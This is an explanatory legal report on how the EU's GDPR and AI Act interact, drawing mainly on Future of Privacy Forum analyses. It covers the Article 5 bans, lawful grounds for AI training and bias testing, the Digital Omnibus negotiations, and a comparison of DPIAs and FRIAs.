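# Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna on how the GDPR and the EU AI Act fit together

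## Zanfir-Fortuna, the two laws, and which one takes priority

Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna is a data protection lawyer and Vice President for Global Privacy at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit research and policy organisation. She previously worked at the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data. Her field includes how two EU laws apply to the same AI systems: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which has applied in stages since February 2025. Much of the detailed work comes from colleagues on the FPF programme she leads. She is credited on some of it, for example as co-editor, with Bianca-Ioana Marcu, of Curatella's *The Next Decade of Data Protection* (2026), a symposium report. Two other FPF texts are more relevant to which law takes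 priority. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* opened a series of posts in February 2026 on the practices the AI Act bans. *2026: A Year at the Crossroads for Global Data Protection and Privacy* is a first-person essay from January 2026 on the pressures facing data protection law. It is unconfirmed whether she wrote either text, and no signed statement by her on which law takes priority is known, so the arguments below are attributed to FPF.

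### What each law regulates

The GDPR applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, with or without AI. It gives effect to the fundamental right to the protection of personal data under Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Most duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data. Some fall on the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A controller needs one of the six lawful grounds in Article 6, such as consent or legitimate interests. Article 9 also bans the processing of sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, with some exceptions. Independent national data protection authorities enforce the law, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings them together and issues common guidance.

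The AI Act is mainly product safety law. It places duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. A bank that buys software to analyse its calls will usually be a deployer under the AI Act and a controller under the GDPR, so it has two sets of duties for the same tool.

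The AI Act sets stricter rules for AI that poses greater risks. Article 5 prohibits the riskiest practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images and emotion recognition at work. Violating these prohibitions can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. High-risk AI systems may enter the market but must meet detailed requirements. They include systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems in regulated products. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, and most have few or no duties. National market surveillance authorities, a type of body taken from product safety law, do most of the enforcement.

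In *EU AI Act*, a comparison for the privacy profession's association IAPP, Fazlioglu (2026) says the two laws follow different regulatory logics, because the AI Act regulates products with individual rights in mind while the GDPR establishes such rights directly. This is true of most of the AI Act, but not all of it. The GDPR is based on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU legislate on personal data. The AI Act is based on Article 114, the internal market power, and also on Article 16 for its limits on certain police uses of biometric and profiling systems. Those limits are therefore data protection rules themselves. The workplace rules discussed below are not among those limits.

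### Article 2(7) of the AI Act

Article 2(7) of the AI Act governs its relationship with the GDPR. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, replaced the wording in July 2026, and the paragraph now has two sentences. Under the first, EU law on personal data, privacy and confidential communications applies to any personal data processed in connection with the AI Act's rights and obligations. Under the second, the AI Act "shall not affect" four instruments: the GDPR, its counterpart for EU institutions, the ePrivacy Directive on electronic communications, and the Law Enforcement Directive on police use of data.

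The second sentence makes two exceptions. Article 4a permits using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Article 59 covers the reuse of personal data in regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments supervised by an authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new text, shows that the general rule stayed the same and only the first exception changed, from Article 10(5) to Article 4a. If the AI Act displaced the GDPR wherever it was the more specific law, there would have been little reason to name these two articles as exceptions.

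Lawyers normally settle a conflict between two laws of equal rank by letting the special law override the general one (*lex specialis*) and the later law override the earlier. Both rules would favour the AI Act. FPF argues that Article 2(7) rules out the first, because the legislature did not designate the AI Act as *lex specialis*. Markus Wünschelbaum, who advises the Hamburg data protection authority but writes in a personal capacity, agrees in *Without Prejudice to What?* (October 2026) that the clause excludes the ordinary result.

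FPF also objects to how the European Commission described the relationship in its non-binding February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. The Commission wrote that the data protection laws "remain unaffected and continue to apply alongside the AI Act", which FPF finds weaker than the Act's own "shall not affect". The difference is small, since "remain unaffected" repeats the Act almost word for word and only "alongside" suggests two laws of equal standing.

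The two laws may well have equal standing, however. FPF summarizes its argument by saying that the GDPR "takes priority in application", which goes further than Article 2(7). That clause leaves the GDPR intact but does not place it above the AI Act. The EDPB has faced the same issue with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which also applies without prejudice to the GDPR. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) records that respondents welcomed its confirmation that the DSA and the GDPR have the same hierarchical value and need a compatible reading. The EDPB was not discussing the AI Act, but it is hard to see why the answer should differ, since the AI Act is also an EU regulation of the same rank and has a similar clause.

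### The hard case: a banned practice that the GDPR might allow

FPF asks which law prevails when a practice banned under Article 5 of the AI Act is also a solely automated decision that meets one of the exceptions in Article 22 GDPR. Article 22 generally bars solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, but makes exceptions for those that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

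Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, for example, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The sixth post in the series, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* (March 2026), explains that the Commission reads the ban as covering recruitment, but not inferring emotions from written text or detecting pain or fatigue. In its reading, the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing fraud or protecting property, and the medical exception does not cover monitoring stress or burnout. FPF considers it unclear whether the ban covers inferring intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign, or meeting transcription tools that detect emotions as a secondary function.

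A call centre might use software that infers irritation from its agents' voices and automatically cuts the bonuses of those who score badly. Even if each agent had given explicit consent of a kind the GDPR accepts, which is unlikely because employees are rarely free to refuse, the exception in Article 22 would lift only that article's bar. The call centre would still need a lawful ground and would still have to meet the GDPR's other requirements. Nothing in the GDPR would oblige or entitle it to run the software, so it could obey both the GDPR and the AI Act by leaving the software switched off.

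The GDPR and the AI Act would truly conflict only if the GDPR required something the AI Act forbids, or guaranteed it as a right. The GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by law comes closest. But if a national statute required employers to monitor emotions, that statute would conflict with the AI Act, not with the GDPR, and EU law takes precedence over national law.

The EDPB has reasoned in this way about the DSA, which bans online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with their sensitive data. In the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), dated September, the EDPB says the ban applies even where the platform has a lawful ground under Article 6 of the GDPR and a valid exception under Article 9. It describes the ban as complementing the GDPR's own prohibitions. By the same reasoning, an employer with an exception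 under Article 22 of the GDPR should remain bound by the AI Act.

FPF's position has some merit. The GDPR strikes a balance between data protection and other interests, and its exceptions are part of that balance, so a later law that leaves an exception with nothing to apply to arguably "affects" the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice has also refused to let legislation alter the list of lawful grounds for processing data or fix the balancing of interests in advance for all cases. But the leading judgments, *ASNEF* and *Breyer*, concerned national rules, and a member state has less freedom here than the EU legislature. The Article 5 ban also leaves the list unchanged. It removes a type of system from the workplace, whatever lawful ground the employer might have had for processing the data.

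### The Hungarian bank case

Data protection authorities had dealt with emotion recognition before the AI Act existed. In February 2022 the Hungarian authority fined Budapest Bank about €650,000. The bank had used AI software to measure customers' emotions in recorded calls and move the most upset callers to the front of the queue for a callback. The authority found that the bank had violated, among other things, the principles of lawfulness, transparency and purpose limitation, and the right to object. It gave the bank 60 days to comply. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a court later upheld the decision.

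The software also analysed employees' voices. According to FPF, the authority held that employees' interests had to be balanced separately because of their subordinate position. The AI Act's ban rests on much the same concern, but it protects only employees and students, so it does not cover the bank's analysis of customers. Inferring a customer's emotions from voice data is a high-risk use, which a bank may pursue if it meets the Act's requirements and the GDPR allows it. For a tool that picks up both sides of a call, the Commission's guidelines contain only a brief instruction that the deployer should ensure the tool tracks no employees and has sufficient safeguards.

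The Hungarian case gives the Article 22 puzzle little support. To show that the GDPR might permit a banned practice, FPF cites authorities that found only fixable infractions in the use of emotion recognition, but it doesn't name the decisions. If the Hungarian decision is among them, the fix was to stop analysing emotions, which the AI Act now also requires for employees. Article 22 also applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and assigning someone a place in a callback queue is not obviously such a decision.

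A mismatch in definitions looks more likely to decide real disputes. The GDPR requires biometric data to allow or confirm a person's unique identification, a condition missing from the AI Act's definition. The Commission says each law uses its own definition. FPF replies that recital 14 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, calls for interpreting the term in the light of the GDPR. FPF also warns that under the GDPR's stricter test, many emotion recognition systems would escape the ban. The Hungarian authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, not as biometric data under Article 9 of the GDPR. If that classification carried over to the AI Act, the same software, used on employees today, might fall outside the Article 5 ban.

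The Commission has the better argument here. The legislature left the identification condition out of the operative text, and a recital cannot add it. If the ban required identification, it would also lose most of its purpose, since software can recognise anger in a voice without knowing whose voice it is. Still, the question is open until a court rules on it.

### "Without prejudice" as coordination

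In Wünschelbaum's view, clauses like Article 2(7), which appear in several of the EU's digital laws, keep the GDPR as the framework for assessing personal data use, while the newer laws supply some of the content. He therefore would not ask which law prevails. He finds that a newer law can serve one of three functions within the GDPR. It can create a legal obligation, which then serves as a lawful ground. It can supply a value judgement for the balancing of interests. Or it can narrow the lawful grounds available, as the Digital Markets Act does when it requires large platforms to get consent before combining certain personal data across services. In practice, he would identify which function the newer rule performs, check that it meets the legal standard for that function, and make sure it respects the limits in the Charter.

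Wünschelbaum does not apply the test to Article 5 of the AI Act, but it fits the call centre quite well. He argues that whether an interest is "legitimate" under the GDPR depends on the legal standards that apply to the activity. An employer can hardly claim a legitimate interest in running a system that the law forbids it to run. The ban then affects the outcome under the GDPR too, and a data protection authority could reach the same result as a market surveillance authority. The test fits less well where the employer relies on consent, because no interests are balanced. The ban would have to narrow the GDPR's legal grounds themselves, and he regards the Digital Markets Act's narrowing of them as an accepted exception. For consent, the simpler argument that consent under one law does not lift a ban in another is enough.

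His approach lets the AI Act influence what the GDPR requires, whereas FPF starts from the premise that the AI Act must not change the GDPR. Under both approaches, workplace emotion recognition software is switched off, so FPF's question about which law prevails doesn't need an answer in that case.

### Dates now in force and the missing guidelines

The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. It mainly postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates.

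| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, including workplace emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules and most other provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
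| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I |

FPF says enforcement of the prohibitions began on 2 August 2025, while the European Commission lists the start of enforcement under 2 August 2026. Until December 2027, a bank that analyses its customers' emotions must meet the AI Act's transparency requirements but not its delayed high-risk requirements, and the GDPR remains the main constraint. The GDPR may itself change. According to Fazlioglu, a separate proposal from November 2025, the GDPR Omnibus, was still going through the legislative process in late October 2026.

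The Commission and the EDPB have promised joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. The EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* announcement of October 2025 confirmed that work with the Commission's AI Office was under way. A month later, Andrews reported in *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says* that the European Data Protection Supervisor expected them early in 2026. In March an EU official told Bertuzzi (2026), for *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*, that a draft for consultation would follow in the coming months. In June, Roccia's *A view from Brussels* said the draft "could come soon" and a final version might follow by the end of the year. No published draft is known as of early December 2026. An EDPB legal officer in June named transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability as topics, but not Article 5, so the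 guidelines may not answer FPF's question.

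## Lawful grounds for training AI and for using sensitive data to detect bias

The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so a company that trains or tests an AI system on personal data needs a legal ground under the GDPR. Any use of personal data requires one of the grounds in Article 6, which are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task and legitimate interests. Sensitive data also require an Article 9 exception, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests, which AI developers often rely on, are not among these exceptions. A company that is allowed to train a model on its customers' purchase histories might therefore still not be allowed to train it on their health records.

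Classifying an AI system as high-risk provides neither a legal ground for processing personal data nor an exception for processing sensitive data. Under recital 63 of the AI Act, the classification should not be taken to mean that using the system is lawful under data protection law, and the Act provides no legal ground for processing personal data except where it specifically does so. A bank's credit scoring software could therefore meet every high-risk requirement and still infringe the GDPR. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission similarly states in its guidelines that a practice not banned by Article 5 may still be unlawful, for instance because it lacks a legal basis under data protection law.

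### Bias detection: from Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Bias detection is one of the few areas where the AI Act specifically permits the use of sensitive data. To find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, a provider usually needs to know who belongs to that group. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data sets for bias and correct it, and Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let them process sensitive data for this purpose exceptionally, and only as far as strictly necessary.

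The European Union's AI Omnibus deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. The provider must still meet six conditions, all at once:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose.
- Technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, protect the sensitive data.
- Only authorised people with confidentiality obligations have access, and the provider documents that access.
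- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or once the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's GDPR records explain why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

In Article 4a(2), the AI Omnibus extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They have no duty to test for bias. If they do test, the same six conditions apply, and they may look only for biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Recital 9 gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits.

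The move also changes when the provision applies. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 10, but Article 4a already applies so that providers can lawfully prepare for those rules.

The adopted text keeps the "strictly necessary" threshold in both paragraphs. The Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary", but in January 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended keeping strict necessity, as the National Law Review reports. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, supports the wider scope on the ground that algorithmic bias also occurs outside high-risk uses.

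No signed statement by Zanfir-Fortuna on these provisions is known, but the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) commented on them in *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, published in November 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. FPF connected Article 10(5) of the AI Act to Article 9(2)(g) GDPR, which permits the use of sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest, on the basis of EU or national law with suitable safeguards. FPF argued that Article 10(5) could be that law if countering bias counted as a substantial public interest.

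Recital 70 of the final AI Act supplied the missing premise by describing such processing as a matter of substantial public interest within the meaning of Article 9(2)(g). Recital 9 of the AI Omnibus now extends this to the wider group. A recital cannot create a permission by itself, but here it only explains one in the operative text. FPF had assumed a law that obliges companies to process sensitive data, but Article 4a(2) does not oblige them to. That should not matter for Article 9(2)(g), which requires a basis in law, not a duty. But it matters for Article 6, because a company with no duty to test for bias cannot use legal obligation as its lawful ground.

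### An example: testing hiring software for ethnic bias

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and it wants to know whether the software ranks ethnic minority applicants too low. Hiring is a high-risk use, so Article 4a(1) applies. According to FPF's 2022 analysis, a provider that tests its system for bias is likely to be the controller for that testing, and therefore responsible for the GDPR duties.

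The company first needs a lawful ground under Article 6 GDPR. From 2 December 2027 it can rely on a legal obligation, because Article 10 of the AI Act will then require it to look for bias. Until then, legitimate interests are the more natural choice, and the company has to weigh its interest against those of the applicants. It also needs an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, and for this it can rely on Article 9(2)(g) GDPR together with Article 4a of the AI Act.

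The company should begin with fictional applications that are identical except for the applicants' names. If these are enough to find and correct the bias, the company does not need real people's ethnicity and is not allowed to collect it. They might not be enough, because the software could have learned to mark down certain schools or postcodes that are more common in one group, and changing names would not reveal this. The company could then ask a sample of real applicants for their ethnicity and store each answer with that person's score, under a code instead of a name. It could not also ask about religion or health unless it could show a strict need for each.

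Employers hold the applications, and Article 4a(2) now lets an employer record ethnicity for its own bias tests. On a literal reading, though, the ban on access by other parties stops the employer from passing those records to the software company. The company would have to ask the applicants itself, or let the employer run the test and send back only anonymous totals.

Suppose the test shows that the software shortlists 30% of majority applicants but only 18% of equally qualified minority applicants. The company retrains the software, repeats the test and finds that the gap has closed. It must now delete the ethnicity data, even if the retention period has months left. If the period ends before the company has corrected the bias, it must still delete the data then. Article 4a has no express rule for a test that finds no bias, but the data would have served their purpose, so the GDPR's limits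 on storage would also require deletion. A later version of the software may need a new test with newly collected data.

Collecting data from public profiles would be cheaper. Article 10(5) set no conditions for this, as FPF pointed out in 2022, and Article 4a sets none either. The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", but FPF noted that the EDPB and an Advocate General at the Court of Justice read it narrowly. The Court itself interpreted it strictly in *Meta Platforms* in July 2023. FPF also cited the enforcement actions against Clearview AI, which scraped photographs from the web for facial recognition. It considered consent often unfeasible and legitimate interests of limited use for sensitive data.

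The hiring company would be unwise to scrape applicants' photographs from a professional network to infer their race. Posting a photograph there is hardly a public statement about ethnicity. Software that infers race from such photographs might also fall under the AI Act's Article 5 ban on biometric categorisation, although the ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired data sets.

### Training AI on the basis of legitimate interests

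Article 4a covers only bias detection. For training, developers mostly rely on legitimate interests. The Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB how a company can show that this ground is appropriate. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) accepted that legitimate interests can be appropriate if the company has a legitimate interest, needs the data to pursue it and does not override the interests of the people concerned.

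The French data protection authority, CNIL, explains in *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* that a commercial interest can qualify as a legitimate interest, but not if the company could not legally deploy the system it wants to build. The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act therefore affect developers as well as employers.

The Commission's GDPR Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would add provisions on AI to the GDPR. The two main ones, according to a note from the Council of the EU, are Article 88c, on legitimate interests as a ground for developing and operating AI systems, and Article 9(2)(k), with Article 9(5), which would create an exception for sensitive data. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, minimise the data, be transparent and give people an unconditional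 right to object. The exception for sensitive data would apply where removing the data is not feasible.

### The objection from technology neutrality

A January 2026 essay from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), which Zanfir-Fortuna may or may not have written, describes two policy shifts in this proposal. The first is that the proposal "entertains the end of technology-neutral data protection law". The GDPR protects people in the same way whatever technique a company uses, because otherwise companies could escape the rules by changing technique (recital 15). The proposal mentions AI in the rules on legitimate interests and sensitive data, and FPF also sees AI's influence in the new definition of "scientific research".

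Latvia's government made much the same objection in March 2026, in comments circulated by the Council of the EU (2026). It warned that an exception for a single technology could undermine neutrality and fragment the law.

The objection is stronger for sensitive data than for legitimate interests. Any company can already invoke legitimate interests, whether or not it uses AI, so Article 88c would mostly confirm an existing option. Article 9(2)(k) would lift a ban only for AI developers. A hospital supplier that analyses patient files with conventional statistics could not use the exception, but a competitor that trains an AI model on files containing the same kind of leftover sensitive data could.

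CERRE replies that codifying legitimate interests confirms that large-scale training does not always need consent, which removes significant legal uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe. It also warns that other parts of the proposal could bring uncertainty back. Industry groups want the rule in an article. IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), from September, objected to a draft that mentioned legitimate interests only in a recital, because national authorities might interpret it differently. This is a fair point about certainty, but it does not answer the neutrality objection, because the legislature could confirm that training may rest on legitimate interests without giving AI its own exception from Article 9.

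The second policy shift FPF identifies, and perhaps the more consequential in its view, is a narrower definition of personal data. Under the Commission's text, a company that holds coded records and has no reasonable means of identifying anyone would not be processing personal data, even if a later recipient could identify the people. FPF concludes that the company could publish the records or share them with that recipient outside the GDPR. The Commission was building on the *SRB* judgment of September 2025, in which the Court of Justice accepted that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. FPF fears that a fixed rule would leave authorities little room to apply the Court's test case by case. It also expects effects abroad, since countries including Brazil and India have borrowed the GDPR's definition.

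The digital rights network EDRi shares the concern. Its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) argues that *SRB* dealt with very specific facts and cannot support a general redefinition of personal data, and that many other EU laws rely on the GDPR's concept. In March, EDRi welcomed the Council's first changes in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) but still called for rejecting the whole proposal.

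### The Council and Parliament positions

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A compromise text of 15 April had rejected Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the final position restores it as Article 88bis. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that since February the member states had opposed the Commission's change to the definition of personal data. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the Council's text in detail.

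| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests | New Article 88c for developing and operating AI | Article 88bis, with safeguards and the Article 21 right to object on any lawful ground |
| Sensitive data | Exception where removal is not feasible | Exception for incidental leftovers only; companies must delete what they find or, if they cannot, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |
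| Personal data | Not personal for a holder who cannot identify the person, even if a later recipient can | Definition unchanged; under new Article 25a, pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party who cannot identify the person, but passing them to someone who can falls under the GDPR |

Under Article 25a, a company could no longer give coded records to someone able to decode them and stay outside the GDPR, which closes the gap FPF had described. The article still brings back part of the Commission's idea. The exception for sensitive data would not help the hiring company either, because it does not cover data collected deliberately.

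The privacy group noyb opposes the new AI article. In *AI* (2026), a statement of 23 October, it says companies would automatically have an overriding interest in using personal data for AI, including data that people entered decades ago. That is an overstatement if Article 88bis refers to the existing ground in Article 6, as KIberblick reports, because the balancing of interests would then still apply. noyb's claim that the added safeguards already apply is stronger. Article 21 already lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests, but a company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. The Council seems to offer people less here than the Commission, which proposed an unconditional right to object.

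Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council position, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany reportedly complained about trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, and noyb counts it among the supporters of the AI article.

Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and Rudl expects one in February 2027. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June, which largely preserves the safeguards for individual rights and automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In early October, the camps in Parliament were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The group noyb analysed over 1,000 amendments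 on the GDPR and ePrivacy rules for its *Ranking* (2026). Negotiations between the institutions can start only once Parliament has decided, so the current GDPR will govern AI training well into 2027.

### Whether a model can itself be personal data

How the GDPR affects a finished model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. A language model stores what it learns as numerical weights rather than readable records, but it can sometimes reproduce text from its training data. According to FPF, by 2024 lawyers largely agreed that training involves personal data and that a model's output may contain personal data, but they disagreed about whether the weights and other components in between do.

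The Irish authority also asked the EDPB whether models trained on personal data are anonymous. The Board answered in Opinion 28/2024 that such models "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, directly or through queries, must be insignificant. If a company trained its model unlawfully, that breach may make later use of the model unlawful as well, unless the model is anonymous, in which case the GDPR does not apply to its later operation.

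FPF's essay focuses on how the Board framed the question rather than on its criteria. The Board assessed the model as a whole, not the pieces of information inside it, and may have begun, "intentionally or not", a shift from regulating items of personal data to regulating "personal" models. FPF adds that the Board did not explain what this would mean for individual rights. If someone demands erasure, a company might be able to suppress one address in a model's output, but it is unclear what the company would have to erase if the whole model is that person's data.

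There is little evidence for such a shift. The Board took its framing from the Irish authority's request, which asked when an AI model can be considered anonymous. Its criteria also still concern individual items of information, because they depend on whether someone can extract information about particular people. FPF itself saw no regulatory action that used the Opinion in 2025.

A copyright judgment revived FPF's interest. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. It found that song lyrics were "reproducibly contained and fixed in the model weights" and treated the models as copies of the lyrics. An appeal was pending in January 2026.

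The finding has limited value for data protection. Copyright law covers the copying of works, while the GDPR covers information that relates to an identifiable person. Famous lyrics also recur throughout the web, so a model is more likely to memorise them than a private address that appears once. But the finding weakens the argument that weights are mere numbers and can never contain personal data.

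The Commission already assumes that they can in its GDPR Omnibus proposal. Article 9(5) of the proposal would require companies to remove sensitive data they identify in a training set or in the model itself, so the duty applies to the individual items and not to the model as a whole.

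## Impact assessments, automated decisions and who is responsible

Courts and data protection authorities were ruling on automated decisions under the GDPR before the EU had an AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's May 2022 report, *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, covers more than 70 of their rulings, decisions and guidelines. Zanfir-Fortuna co-wrote the report, and ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?*, a licensed reprint of its introduction, lists her and Sebastião Barros Vale, then an EU policy counsel at the Forum, as the authors.

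They searched public documents released up to April 2022 in 18 countries of the European Economic Area and the UK, as well as those of the European Data Protection Supervisor. They found 19 court rulings and more than 50 decisions, opinions and guidelines from data protection authorities, and filled in the facts from press releases, annual reports and news stories. The collection shows how authorities apply the GDPR once a dispute reaches them, but not how common unlawful automated decisions are, since many never lead to a published case.

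The report's main finding is that the GDPR's protection against automated decisions goes well beyond Article 22, because any automated decision using personal data needs a lawful ground and must respect principles such as fairness. Facial recognition at schools in France and Sweden failed for lack of a lawful ground, so there was no need to decide whether Article 22 applied. The Dutch authority found a benefits-fraud algorithm discriminatory, and therefore unfair, because it took account of applicants' dual nationality. In the Budapest Bank case, the Hungarian authority concluded early on that the software made no direct decisions, so it did not assess Article 22, but it still found breaches.

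Article 22 still gives people additional rights to have a human step in, to give their view and to contest the decision. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022) add in their slides, *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*, that most authorities require a detailed account of a system's logic only for Article 22 decisions. The Austrian authority was an exception, recognising a right to know how a company had calculated a marketing score.

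The two authors and their FPF colleague Katerina Demetzou developed the subject in "The Thin Red Line", which draws on the case law and takes a global perspective. The paper won the article category of the 2023 Stefano Rodotà Award, according to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU (*Congratulations to the winners of Stefano Rodotà Data Protection Award 2023*, 2023).

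### Provider and deployer, controller and processor

In November 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) applied these cases to the AI Act proposal, in the same analysis that dealt with bias detection. Its authorship is unconfirmed, so this report attributes the arguments to FPF rather than to Zanfir-Fortuna.

According to FPF, the roles depend on the phase. During development, the provider is usually the controller because it decides which personal data to use for building and testing the system. It is also the controller when it carries out the monitoring that the AI Act requires after sale. Once a customer uses the system on real people, that customer, the deployer, becomes the controller. The provider may then act as a processor, for example if it maintains the system and handles data on the deployer's instructions.

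The AI Act places most of its duties on providers, whereas the GDPR makes the deployer responsible for how the system uses personal data. A bank that buys scoring software did not choose the training data and may not be able to inspect the model, but customers will direct their GDPR complaints at the bank. The Italian authority fined the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho for failing to check the accuracy of automated decisions about their riders. FPF points out that Article 22 of the GDPR does not explicitly require such checks.

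FPF also asked whether a provider might be a joint controller with its customers, since the AI Act requires it to define the system's intended purpose. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the Court of Justice held that a religious community could be a joint controller of notes its members took while preaching door to door, even though the community had no access to them. The comparison looks weak for ordinary software sales. The community organised and encouraged the preaching, whereas a software company that states what its product is for does not decide whether a bank scores a particular customer. However, a provider that reuses customers' data to improve its own product would probably be a controller for that reuse.

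### The DPIA and the FRIA compared

Both laws can require an assessment before a deployer starts using a system. The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) comes from Article 35 GDPR and the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from Article 27 of the AI Act.

| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Any controller, public or private | Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
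| Trigger | Processing likely to put people at high risk, with or without AI | First use of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except in critical infrastructure |
| Rights covered | People's rights and freedoms, with data protection at the centre | All fundamental rights |
| Content | The processing and its purposes, its necessity and proportionality, the risks, the safeguards | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, who is affected, specific risks of harm, human oversight, what happens if harm occurs |
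| Who is told | The data protection authority, but only if a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority, with few exceptions |
| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 |

Article 26(9) of the AI Act links the two laws by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to use the provider's instructions when they carry out a DPIA. In those instructions, the provider must state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the human oversight it needs, which a deployer would struggle to establish alone.

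Article 27(4) originally provided that the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already meets some of the same obligations. The AI Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The Commission's AI Office must design its FRIA questionnaire to allow this.

The amended Article 27(4) saves the deployer from writing the same text twice, but it does not make one assessment count as the other. This falls short of the mutual recognition that Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) recommended to the European Parliament's industry committee in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*. They found that the two assessments differ in scope, supervision and procedure, which creates duplication and uncertainty.

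### An example: a bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank buys an AI system that scores consumer loan applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends refusal below 40. As the controller, the bank already needs a DPIA, because the GDPR requires one for systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects. From December 2027 it also needs a FRIA, because Article 27 covers credit scoring even when the deployer is a private company. As FPF noted, the 2021 proposal excluded scoring systems that small providers built for their own use. The adopted Act instead excludes only systems that detect financial fraud.

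Much of the work overlaps, so the bank can describe once how its lending process works and how loan officers review the recommendations. It can also take the error rates from the provider's instructions and analyse whether the score disadvantages people with short credit histories, such as recent immigrants.

Other parts appear in only one of the assessments. Under the GDPR, the bank must justify the data it uses, for example by explaining why it needs two years of account transactions when six months might do. It must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. In the FRIA, the bank must state how long and how often it will use the system, and how refused applicants can complain. It must also consider everyone the system is likely to affect, which could include an applicant's family, even if the bank holds no data about them. The bank must then send the results to the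 market surveillance authority.

Under Article 27(4), a DPIA can supply parts of the FRIA, but a bank cannot count a completed FRIA as its DPIA.

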